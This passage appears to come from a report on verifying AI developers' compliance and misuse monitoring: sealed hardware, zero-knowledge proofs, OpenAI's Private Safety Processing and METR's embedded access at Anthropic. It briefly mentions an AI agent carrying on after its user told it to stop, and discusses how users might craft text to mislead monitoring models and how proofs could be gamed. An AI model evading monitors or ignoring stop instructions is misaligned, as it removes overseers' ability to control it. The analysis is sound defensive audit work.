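A plan can restrict the output much further, to a single yes or no, which is one bit of information. The last step of the plan can be a few lines of ordinary code that release only a 0 or a 1, so no more than one bit can leave the TEE per run, whatever the language model outputs. An auditor might ask every week whether the company left more than 1% of flagged cases unreviewed for over 24 hours.

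This protects users well if the question is about thousands of them, but badly if it is about one. A "yes" to whether a particular account had asked about abortion would reveal something very private in a single bit. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2²⁰ possible combinations, slightly more than a million, so someone who could choose the questions freely might identify one account among a million in twenty runs. The plan therefore has to limit both the questions and the number of runs.

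A yes-or-no answer is also coarse evidence. If the weekly answer is "no", the company may have missed its deadline in 0.9% of cases or in none. The auditor can't look at any late cases to find out what went wrong.

The model's errors matter more when the harm is rare. If a million conversations include 100 in which someone is planning an attack, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. The answer to "Did anyone plan an attack?" would then be "yes" whether or not anyone had. Requiring more flags for a "yes" doesn't help much, because 100 real cases barely change a total of 10,000. The auditor would have to measure the model's error rate before relying on such an answer.

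### Appeals and the public ledger

An appeals process handles false alarms. When the model flags something, the party responsible has a limited time to show that the flag is wrong. It can propose a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that caused the flag, and have the TEE run the check again. It can also propose a second question. For example, if the model flagged a public figure's name, the answer might show that this was the internal name of a product. Both kinds of appeal run inside the TEE, under prompts that both sides have signed, so the other side sees no additional records.

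A dishonest party could keep submitting small changes until the flag disappeared. To discourage that, the TEE keeps a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. It records every rejected question and every appeal, successful or not. For each successful appeal, it adds a summary of a few words, such as "corrected a misspelled name". The public could then distinguish a company that made one quick correction from one that made forty failed attempts. The ledger contains no raw conversations, but even a short summary might reveal something about the case if an appeal concerned a single unusual one.

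The designers think this process can settle almost any dispute, because a party the model wrongly flags will have evidence to clear itself. This seems too optimistic. A novelist who asks an AI model about poisons may have no record that proves she is writing a novel. The end user may not even know about the flag, since the parties to the plan are usually companies.

Appeals also correct only false alarms, because a developer has no reason to report its own violations when the model misses them. The designers suggest making the model more sensitive and using appeals to deal with the additional false alarms. That works for a few dozen flags, but nobody could appeal 10,000.

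### Why the auditor has to come back

A weekly "no" from the TEE shows that the agreed check ran on the data it received and found nothing. The company could still be doing the forbidden thing in another system whose data never reaches the TEE. This is another form of the completeness problem. The designers call the missing assurance a "negative commitment", meaning proof that nothing else is going on.

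The proposed solution relies on an independent evaluator, who first spends time inside the company with access to its data and part of its code. She decides which questions are worth asking, such as whether the company trained a model on certain personal data, and turns one of them into a plan that the trusted execution environment (TEE) can run every week. Later she returns to check that the company's working systems still feed data to the TEE, and to look for new questions.

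If she came back every three months, the TEE would produce about 13 answers between visits. A company that expected her could disconnect part of its traffic the day after she left and reconnect it the day before she returned, so unannounced visits would be better. The TEE could also fetch records directly from the company's systems, instead of having someone upload them. That would make it harder to leave records out, though the company would still run the systems that created them.

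The evaluator may still see some user records while she decides what to ask, but under this arrangement she doesn't have to stay and read new conversations every week.

### How far the prototype is from use

The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, but its designers do not claim that it is secure. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and restarting the TEE may erase the plans and the data. The designers also say that nobody motivated to break its guarantees has tested it. They invited other people to try writing plans for their own problems, which would at least show how hard it is for two sides to agree on a plan.

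Its security also depends on the hardware, which has known flaws and may have others that researchers haven't found yet. How much this matters depends on who is involved. Two acquaintances comparing notes may be happy to trust Amazon's cloud, but two rival governments would have to examine the chips and software much more carefully.

The language model may also lack information it needs. If staff close cases with an internal code such as "R4", even an excellent model can't assess whether they made the right decision unless someone explains the code.

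*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related research system that adds a separate model to monitor the ones that process the data. The monitor comes from a different vendor and model family, to avoid bias in its judgements. But one of the experiments used 250 summaries of Wikipedia articles in place of private documents. Real conversations are much messier, and some users want to conceal what they are doing.

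Those people might write text to mislead the model that reads it. Because the model is open, they can study a copy beforehand. The designers propose choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a filter that the other can't inspect. A closed model would be harder to study, but at least one side would have to trust a model it couldn't examine.

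## Cryptographic proofs of compliance

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a company's result without relying on sealed hardware. The company runs the agreed check on its own computers and produces a file that outsiders can verify with ordinary software. A false claim has practically no chance of passing. Proving a simple claim about records, such as whether every user of a restricted tool passed an identity check, should take little computing power. Proving what a large AI model did is much harder, although researchers made rapid progress in 2026.

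### Locking a million records

A cryptographic commitment fixes data without revealing it. It is usually built from a hash function, which produces the fingerprints mentioned earlier, typically 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, so a developer that has published a file's fingerprint can't swap the file later without being detected.

A fingerprint hides a record only if nobody can guess the record's contents. An auditor who wondered about a particular person could hash "Maria Lopez, passed, 3 March" and compare the result with the published fingerprints. The developer prevents this by mixing a long random number into each record before hashing it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in commitments to a model's weights.

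A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines a million of these fingerprints into one. The developer joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number. After 20 rounds only one is left, the root, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. To show that a record is in the tree, the developer reveals it along with the 20 partner fingerprints on its path to the root, which take up 640 bytes. The auditor repeats the 20 hashes and checks that she gets the same root, but to do this she has to see the record, including the name.

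### Proving something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, and his friend wants to convince him that the colours differ. He holds a ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he brings them out, she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

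Software translates the claim "this record is marked 'passed' and belongs to the tree" into perhaps a million equations. The name, the random number and the partner fingerprints are unknowns in these equations, and the developer commits to their values. In a simplified version of the method, the software uses the error in each equation (the left side minus the right side) as one coefficient of a polynomial. The polynomial is zero everywhere if every equation holds, but at fewer than a million points if even one fails.

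The auditor picks one random point and asks for the polynomial's value there. Liang and colleagues' system has about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, so a false claim about a million equations would have less than a one in 10⁷⁰ chance of giving zero. Further steps force the developer to calculate the value from the numbers it committed to, and random masking keeps the answer from revealing those numbers. The commitment is the weaker part because it is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard for any computer to solve.

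### The identity check, step by step

A developer claims that all one million approved users of a restricted cyber tool passed an identity check before they got access. An auditor could check this claim in four steps.

1. **Commitment.** The developer builds a hash tree from the million records and gives the auditor the root.
2. **Selection.** The auditor picks 3,000 positions in the tree at random.
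3. **Proof.** For each position, the developer proves that it knows a record marked "passed", dated before the user got access, whose fingerprint leads through 20 hashes to the root. The auditor doesn't learn the name or the date.
4. **Count.** The auditor verifies the 3,000 proofs. She counts a missing proof as a failed check, whatever reason the developer gives.

As in the earlier example of late reviews, if 0.1% of the records fail, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one failing record. The records should be in random order, because a record's position in an alphabetical list would reveal part of the name.

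The developer must not control which records are sampled. If it calculated the positions from the root, without an auditor, it could change the random numbers in the records and rebuild the tree until the sample missed all 1,000 bad records. Each attempt would have about a 5% chance of success, so it would need about 20 attempts on average.

The developer may be able to prove a claim this simple for all one million records instead of a sample, which would eliminate the 5% chance of missing the bad ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a method that takes 2.8 microseconds to prove the core of each hash. Building the entire tree takes about two million hashes, or less than six seconds at that rate. Hiding the records and completing the rest of the proof would take longer, but even a total a hundred times higher would be under ten minutes.

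### Missing users and false checks

These proofs apply to the list of users, not to the tool itself, so every proof would still pass if the developer let in another 20,000 customers without listing them. This is the completeness problem again, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

The developer could narrow this gap by making the login system refuse anyone whose record isn't in the tree, and by running that system in sealed hardware. The auditor could also obtain some accounts and ask for their paths to the root. Users could ask for the paths for their own accounts, but a user who got in without an identity check has no reason to report it.

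The second gap is that the "passed" mark may have been false from the start. An employee may have ticked the box without opening the document, or accepted a forged passport. The proof would still be valid, because it only covers what the developer wrote down.

A signature from an outside issuer, such as the vendor that checks the documents, narrows this gap. After each check, the vendor signs a statement giving the user's name, account number, result and date. Only the vendor has the private key needed to sign, but anyone can verify the signature with the vendor's public key. The developer then has to prove that each record contains a valid signature for that account, so it can no longer invent a check or transfer one from another account.

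The developer needs a zero-knowledge proof here because the signature covers the entire statement, so an auditor who verified it directly would have to see the name. If the developer only had to reveal the word "passed", it could have hashed the result and the name separately and opened only the result.

The auditor still has to trust the vendor, which could make mistakes, miss a good forgery or sign whatever a paying client asks for. The vendor's signature also doesn't show that the person using the account today is the one who passed the check.

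### Two research systems and their costs

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies these methods to AI models in a system called ZKAudit. The company commits to its training data and to the finished model's weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the data or the model, with a proof that the company did it correctly.

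ZKAudit was tested on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to 3.5 million parameters, and on a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

The cost of an audit depended mainly on how much training it had to cover. Checking whether the recommender ranked a film too low cost $0.42 for an estimate within five percentage points and $10.59 for one within one point. A copyright check on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how the recommendations would change with different training data or settings, which required training the model twice.

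Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the average cost of auditing the accounts of an S&P 500 company. The comparison is too favorable to their system, because a financial audit covers a whole company and the $8,456 paid for one question about one small model. They also acknowledge that ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against someone manipulating the training data.

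*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, October 2025, later revised) introduces ZKMLOps, which organises existing proof tools into a repeatable audit procedure. In its example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved model calculated a credit score from approved data. The bank commits to the model and puts the approved inputs in a hash tree, much like the identity records.

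A proof for the smallest model tested, which had 110 parameters, took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. A proof for a credit-risk model with 7,800 parameters took 0.7 seconds. Proofs for five versions of MobileNet v2, with 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters, each took just under eight seconds, because the proof tool padded every calculation to the same size. For the two smallest models, proving took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as running the model.

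Scaramuzza and colleagues write that proofs "relocate" the need for trust, rather than eliminate it, to the cryptography and to the link between the proof and the real system. As with the Gemini test, a proof about the approved model doesn't show that customers get that model. They call this the "deployment integrity gap" and suggest closing it with attestation or signed logs. They also leave the auditor to establish where the approved inputs came from, as with the false identity checks.

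### Proofs for large language models

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, has 400.7 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as the largest model in either study. By November 2026, proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters were no longer "computationally prohibitive", as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* had called them that April.

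Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced a particular response to a particular prompt. For 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on Llama 4 Maverick and hides the model's weights. The review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, gives figures for zkLLM, an earlier system from 2024.

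| System | Largest model | Reported proving time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, in Xia and colleagues' review | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Slow |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Total of separate component tests on synthetic data |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge |
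| FlashProve, as described by Solberg | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | By default, checks only one output token per proof |

These times come from different hardware and cover different claims, so they give only a rough idea of progress. The description of FlashProve also comes from a competitor, Solberg.

Both newer systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proof to cover the model they use.

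Sable also does little to protect users' privacy, because whoever verifies the proof needs the prompt and the response. That works for a customer checking her own conversation, but not for an auditor who isn't allowed to read users' conversations. Solberg recommends the system for open models, because repeated proofs would gradually leak a secret model's weights.

Zero-knowledge versions could eventually let a developer prove that an agreed model had processed a million private conversations and flagged 212 of them. If each conversation had 1,000 tokens and the cost per token matched Sable's, the proof would cost about $16,000 and take one GPU about 260 days. A proof covering a random sample of 3,000 conversations would cost about $50.

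Sampling can also reduce the computation needed for the proofs themselves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method where the company commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, then opens a few random paths through it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the opened paths reveal some of the weights and intermediate values, and the check could miss a small deviation elsewhere.

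Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes a long time, is partly random, and needs far more computation than answering a prompt. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with three to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A frontier developer therefore can't yet prove cryptographically that it kept customers' conversations out of its training data.

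Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by testing the finished model. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. It then proves the model's score. This method could show how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but not which data the company trained it on.

### Proofs or sealed hardware

The best argument for proofs is that they involve fewer parties. An auditor doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider, and nobody outside the company holds the records, even in encrypted form. But some proof systems need secret random numbers for setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. ZKAudit can use numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, which are safe as long as at least one participant was honest.

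The auditor must also trust the equations. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does after 12, and Solberg warns that a company could exploit this to pass off a wrong calculation as a correct one. The equations must therefore explicitly limit the size of every number. An error in the equations could be as serious as a flaw in a chip, but unlike a chip, they can be public, so anyone can look for mistakes.

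Sealed hardware slows large calculations much less than cryptographic proofs do. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a response as to compute it. In the older tests that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, sealed hardware at most roughly doubled the running time. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs.

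A more lasting limitation is that someone has to write the claim as a formula. That is easy for "every check came before access" or "no new account uses a banned user's payment card", but impossible for "the company deleted every copy", because no calculation on the records a company supplies can rule out a copy elsewhere. There is also no formula for whether an employee was right to close a case. A company could instead prove that a language model labelled the conversation "harmless", but the proof would be valid even if the label was wrong.

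Cryptographic proofs are the better choice for auditing a list of identity checks, particularly if an outside issuer signs each check. If an audit requires software to read private conversations, sealed hardware is better for now because it can already keep the text hidden with modest overhead.

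## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs both need records, which the developer usually has. But under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI doesn't keep a business customer's conversations, so its staff can't go back and check them for misuse. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), an automated system that looks for misuse across several interactions and reports only the type and severity of any misuse to the company. An outside auditor of this system would have to assess decisions that OpenAI made without seeing the conversations.

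### Why single requests are not enough

ZDR is open to approved customers of OpenAI's API, which businesses use to build its models into their own software. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, it doesn't apply to ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's *Your data* says that for other API customers, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

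OpenAI already screened ZDR traffic for misuse, but only one interaction at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that this was not enough because people probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. An AI agent may also carry on after its user has told it to stop, which can be detected only by comparing the instruction with the agent's later actions.

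Suppose a contractor at a hospital group uses the group's software to prepare a ransomware attack in twelve requests. Suppose also that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is three times as likely as an ordinary engineer to make each request. After one request, the chance that the contractor is an attacker is about 3 in 100,000. If the requests are independent, all twelve multiply the odds by 3¹², or about 531,000, and the chance rises to 84%. A system that judges each request separately never puts the chance above 3 in 100,000. Real requests are not fully independent, so twelve would be weaker evidence than this, but still much stronger than one.

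The system could do this without keeping the text by keeping a running score for each account. But it has to keep something, as Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). OpenAI's terms distinguish customer content from classifier outputs derived from it, and ZDR removes the content from the logs. That wording appears to allow OpenAI to keep such scores.

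### Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's own exceptions

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping text for 30 days from business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Ukrainian report *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) dates the policy to July and adds that it covered entire sessions and would extend to future models of similar capability. Anthropic still offered zero data retention for most of its other models. The retention policy angered some customers that handle large amounts of confidential data.

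In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026). Automated monitoring sends signals straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review the data. The service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention. By late November the replacement was in beta, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

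In its August announcement, OpenAI criticised retention requirements like Anthropic's, without naming the company, and presented PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR. However, its terms as of November allow it, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and apply one of two forms of retention instead.

| Arrangement | When it applies | Where the content is | Review by OpenAI staff |
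|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | The customer has approval and sets up its own storage | Storage that the customer controls | None, apart from the image exception below |
| Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off" | OpenAI has withdrawn ZDR for a model | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | None unless the law requires it, apart from the image exception |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI has withdrawn ZDR and considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity" | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Staff may read the flagged content |

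The power described in the third row matters most to an auditor, because it lets staff read conversations in presumably the most serious cases. The August announcement didn't mention it. Both an auditor and a customer that chose OpenAI because nobody there could read its prompts would need to know how often the company uses it.

### From a request to an alert

Under ZDR with PSP, the hospital group controls the storage that holds the contractor's prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI's automated system analyses them together with related interactions. If it finds a pattern of misuse, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, perhaps "cyber misuse, high". The hospital group receives the full alert and can search its own records to find out who sent the requests. OpenAI can therefore take action against the hospital group without learning the contractor's name. Unlike Clio,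 which discards patterns that involve too few users, this system has to pick out a single customer.

OpenAI decides whether to act based on the alert. If the hospital group disagrees, it can appeal by showing OpenAI some of the conversation or explaining what its staff were doing. It can also share material to help an investigation into confirmed abuse. In either case, the hospital group decides what to share.

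In August OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Private Retention resembles this option, but its entry in the November terms mentions encryption without specifying who holds the keys. If OpenAI held them, the promise that staff can't read the content would depend on OpenAI's internal rules. A customer's contract should specify who holds the keys.

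Images are an exception under every arrangement. US law requires developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI scans uploaded images, keeps any that a classifier flags and has staff review them. The exception is narrow and easy to justify, but it gives OpenAI a way to pass flagged content from a ZDR customer to an employee. An auditor would want to confirm that text can't reach employees the same way.

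ZDR has some smaller exceptions too. Several API features, including file storage, batch jobs and fine-tuning, aren't eligible for it. Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, can leave encrypted intermediate data on GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

### The white paper and the rollout

OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, on the 22nd according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective. The November terms list PSP as a current option and refer customers to an appendix of the white paper for details of Private Retention.

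When OpenAI announced the system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the central claim that it traces patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. A white paper can explain how the design is supposed to do this, but an auditor would still need evidence that the system in use matches the company's description.

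On November 25 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. The product uses confidential computing, the sealed hardware described earlier, to isolate customers' data while the model runs. 凤凰网 reports that it was still in alpha and had no published price.

### Can staff get at the content?

The evidence on this point consists mainly of OpenAI's statements and its contract terms. The contract terms provide some assurance because a customer could sue over a breach, but the customer would first have to discover it.

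Customer-held keys are better evidence because the customer can check some of it directly. Cloud key services commonly log each use of a key, so the hospital group could see when the review system decrypted its records and withdraw the key if something looked wrong. The log wouldn't show what happened to the text afterwards. Software can't ordinarily analyse encrypted text, so it has to decrypt the conversation first, and an engineer who could alter that software might make it save a copy. The model also has to process each prompt in readable form to answer it, before anything is stored.

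Private Inference is meant to protect the data at that stage. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety monitoring as well as privacy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, is more cautious about such systems in general. It says they have real privacy benefits, but that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, network operators and the abuse-monitoring system itself.

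An auditor could test the claim by placing a distinctive invented conversation in a cooperating customer's account and asking an engineer with high-level access to try to retrieve it. She could also check who can change the review software and whether every change is recorded. The announcement and the data terms don't report any such test by an outsider.

Early customers' support doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff can access the content. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), Zach Powers, the security chief of the healthcare AI company Abridge, describes an unusually close partnership with OpenAI and says it gives him confidence in OpenAI, but he doesn't claim to have tested staff access.

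### Counting missed cases with planted conversations

OpenAI's announcement and data terms also give no error rates. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted the lack of detail about false alarms. OpenAI said only that customers could investigate and appeal. Appeals may correct some false alarms, but they can't reveal missed cases, which produce no alert to appeal.

An auditor can measure missed cases with planted test conversations, which require no real user's data. She writes invented misuse scenarios, each a series of related requests, and sends them through accounts that PSP covers. Then

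miss rate = scenarios that produced no alert ÷ scenarios planted.

If 50 of 200 scenarios produce no alert, the miss rate is 25%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. Each scenario counts once, however many requests it contains, because the system is supposed to detect the series as a whole. The scenarios must also differ from one another. If the auditor writes only 20 scenarios and rewords each ten times, the system may catch or miss all ten versions together, and the margin could grow to about 19 points.

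The average miss rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose the auditor runs 100 attacks that each use a single account and 100 that are each spread across several accounts, and the system misses five of the first group and 45 of the second. If nine in ten real attackers use a single account, the system misses about 9% of real attacks. If nine in ten use several accounts, it misses 41%. Nobody knows the real mix, so the auditor should report a separate miss rate for each type of attack.

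Attacks spread across customers may be hard to detect because each ZDR customer stores its own content. OpenAI listed coordination across accounts among the risks, but didn't explain in its announcement whether the automated review can combine content from different customers. If it can't, OpenAI might see that three customers had triggered the same category of alert in one week, but not be able to tell that they were building parts of the same attack.

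With a miss rate in hand, the auditor can estimate how much real misuse went undetected:

real cases ≈ (alerts − false alarms) ÷ (1 − miss rate).

If OpenAI's log shows 90 alerts, of which 30 were false, the system caught 60 real cases. At a miss rate of 25%, there were about 80 real cases in all, so it missed about 20. This calculation needs only counts, but it assumes real attackers are as easy to catch as the invented ones, and real attackers who have studied the system are probably harder.

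It is harder to estimate the number of false alarms by planting accounts. If the 30 false alarms came from 100,000 harmless accounts, the false-alarm rate is 0.03%, and even 10,000 planted harmless accounts would trigger only about three. The auditor would do better to ask customers to check a random sample of their real alerts. They can do this without showing her the conversations, though she would have to rely on their honesty.

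An auditor can't simply sign up under an assumed name to plant the test scenarios, because OpenAI approves ZDR customers individually and those using PSP must set up their own storage. An existing customer could instead mix the scenarios into its ordinary traffic without telling the staff who run the monitoring. The scenarios should use harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, so that the test doesn't produce a working weapon. If the model refuses the third request and the series ends there, the auditor should record a refusal, not a missed alert.

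### Has the monitoring spread to other subjects?

A system that searches for ransomware could also search for union organising or a competitor's product plans. OpenAI describes the alert as "narrowly defined", which limits what leaves the system but not what it looks for. Even an alert that contains only a category and a severity can reveal a lot if the category is sensitive.

Some customers want a stricter limit. Sunil Agrawal, the security chief of the workplace-search company Glean, said in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) that businesses will adopt AI only if they control their data, with "no direct or derivative use beyond the chosen service". Agrawal may not have meant to rule out safety monitoring. But safety alerts are derived from customer data, so a customer that took his standard literally would have to decide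 whether monitoring is part of the service it chose.

The only public evidence of what OpenAI monitors is its usage policies and data terms, which outsiders can compare from month to month. An auditor would need the full list of alert categories, the instructions or training data behind each classifier, and a dated record of every change, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each version. The auditor could also submit test conversations that should not trigger an alert, such as plans for a strike or a merger. An alert would show that the monitoring was too broad, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because OpenAI could be collecting the result through another channel.

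### Does an alert lead to action?

OpenAI would still have records of each alert's time, category and severity, and of what the company did about it. An auditor could examine these records without reading any content, and could calculate how long OpenAI took to decide on high-severity alerts. Customers receive alerts too, so the auditor could compare their lists with OpenAI's, and an alert that appeared on only one list would need an explanation. OpenAI's announcement and terms don't include figures for alerts, response times, suspensions or appeals.

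OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external settings. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review its judgements about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those judgements. These bodies supervise the overall approach internally, but they don't give outsiders evidence that staff handled individual alerts properly.

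Checking whether a decision was right is harder. A firm that tests hospitals' defences and a criminal group posing as such a firm could both trigger "cyber misuse, high", and OpenAI would see identical alerts. The firm can send its contract with the hospital, but the criminals can forge one. The criminals also receive the full alert, which may help them work out what gave them away, and they control the stored conversations that would prove their misuse. If OpenAI suspended everyone who triggered such an alert, it would stop the criminals but also legitimate security work.

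In August, Gogia said the two developers disagreed over who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thought OpenAI's architecture was feasible but hard to verify. He also warned that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to customers without removing it. Anthropic's September replacement also moves much of that burden to customers.

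A large bank may have the staff to investigate an alert, but a ten-person start-up probably doesn't. The content also remains in the customer's storage, and the customer has to protect it. The Next Web notes that retention by the provider is awkward for European companies to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and under rules for health and financial records. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that models with zero retention may help with such requirements, depending on how they are implemented.

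An auditor checking whether OpenAI was right to suspend a customer, or to leave it alone, would have to ask that customer for the conversation. An honest customer may refuse because the conversation contains patients' records or trade secrets, and a dishonest one can give the same reason or supply an edited copy. OpenAI could keep a fingerprint of each conversation, made when its model first processed it, so that the auditor could detect edits by comparing the customer's copy with the fingerprint. OpenAI and its customers would first have to agree that keeping these fingerprints is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR).

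## METR inside Anthropic, and the assessors at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could open the conversation behind an alert if the developer had kept it and allowed her to look, whereas an auditor outside OpenAI would have to ask a customer for it. The agreements cover a good deal of information about AI models but little, and perhaps nothing, about their users.

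### What METR may see and publish

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend).

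This is a large change from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which relied mainly on the company's written answers. An assessor who can search internal systems directly may find a document that nobody thought to mention.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can redact a few narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and dispute the removal in public, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. METR previously commented on redactions in its 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, which found that the company's stated reasons justified them "on balance" and that the public version marked them accurately.

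METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Redactions | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic's approval already covers the whole text | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed | Anthropic may require them; the evaluator may challenge them publicly | None named |
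| Third | Close to an employee's | No approval needed | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so readers couldn't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable review. A favourable one would therefore be weaker evidence than the same review from METR. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

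### Off limits, or only redacted?

Press accounts of the announcement disagree about customer data. CNA carried two versions of a Reuters story that day. The shorter one, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, reports that Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from METR's reports. UA.News describes the same terms. In the longer version, CNA reports that customer data, privileged information and model architecture will "remain off limits".

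The three categories are the same, so the journalists were probably describing one list in different words. Both descriptions could also be right, since Anthropic might bar METR from its customer records and still want the right to remove a customer's message that an employee had pasted into an incident report. Only the exact wording of the agreement would settle the question.

Suppose a classifier flags an account for questions about nerve agents, and an Anthropic employee closes the case because the user seems to be a chemistry teacher. If Anthropic can redact customer data from what METR publishes but must let METR see it, METR can read the conversation and publish a conclusion that the employee was wrong. Anthropic can remove the details, and METR can tell readers that details were removed. If METR can't see customer data, it can read the company's policy and interview the employee, but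 it has to judge the decision from the employee's account.

The public might read the same sentence in either case, such as "we found the review process adequate". Readers can see that a report has been redacted, but they wouldn't know that METR's access had been limited unless METR said so. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers be open about limits on access as well as redactions.

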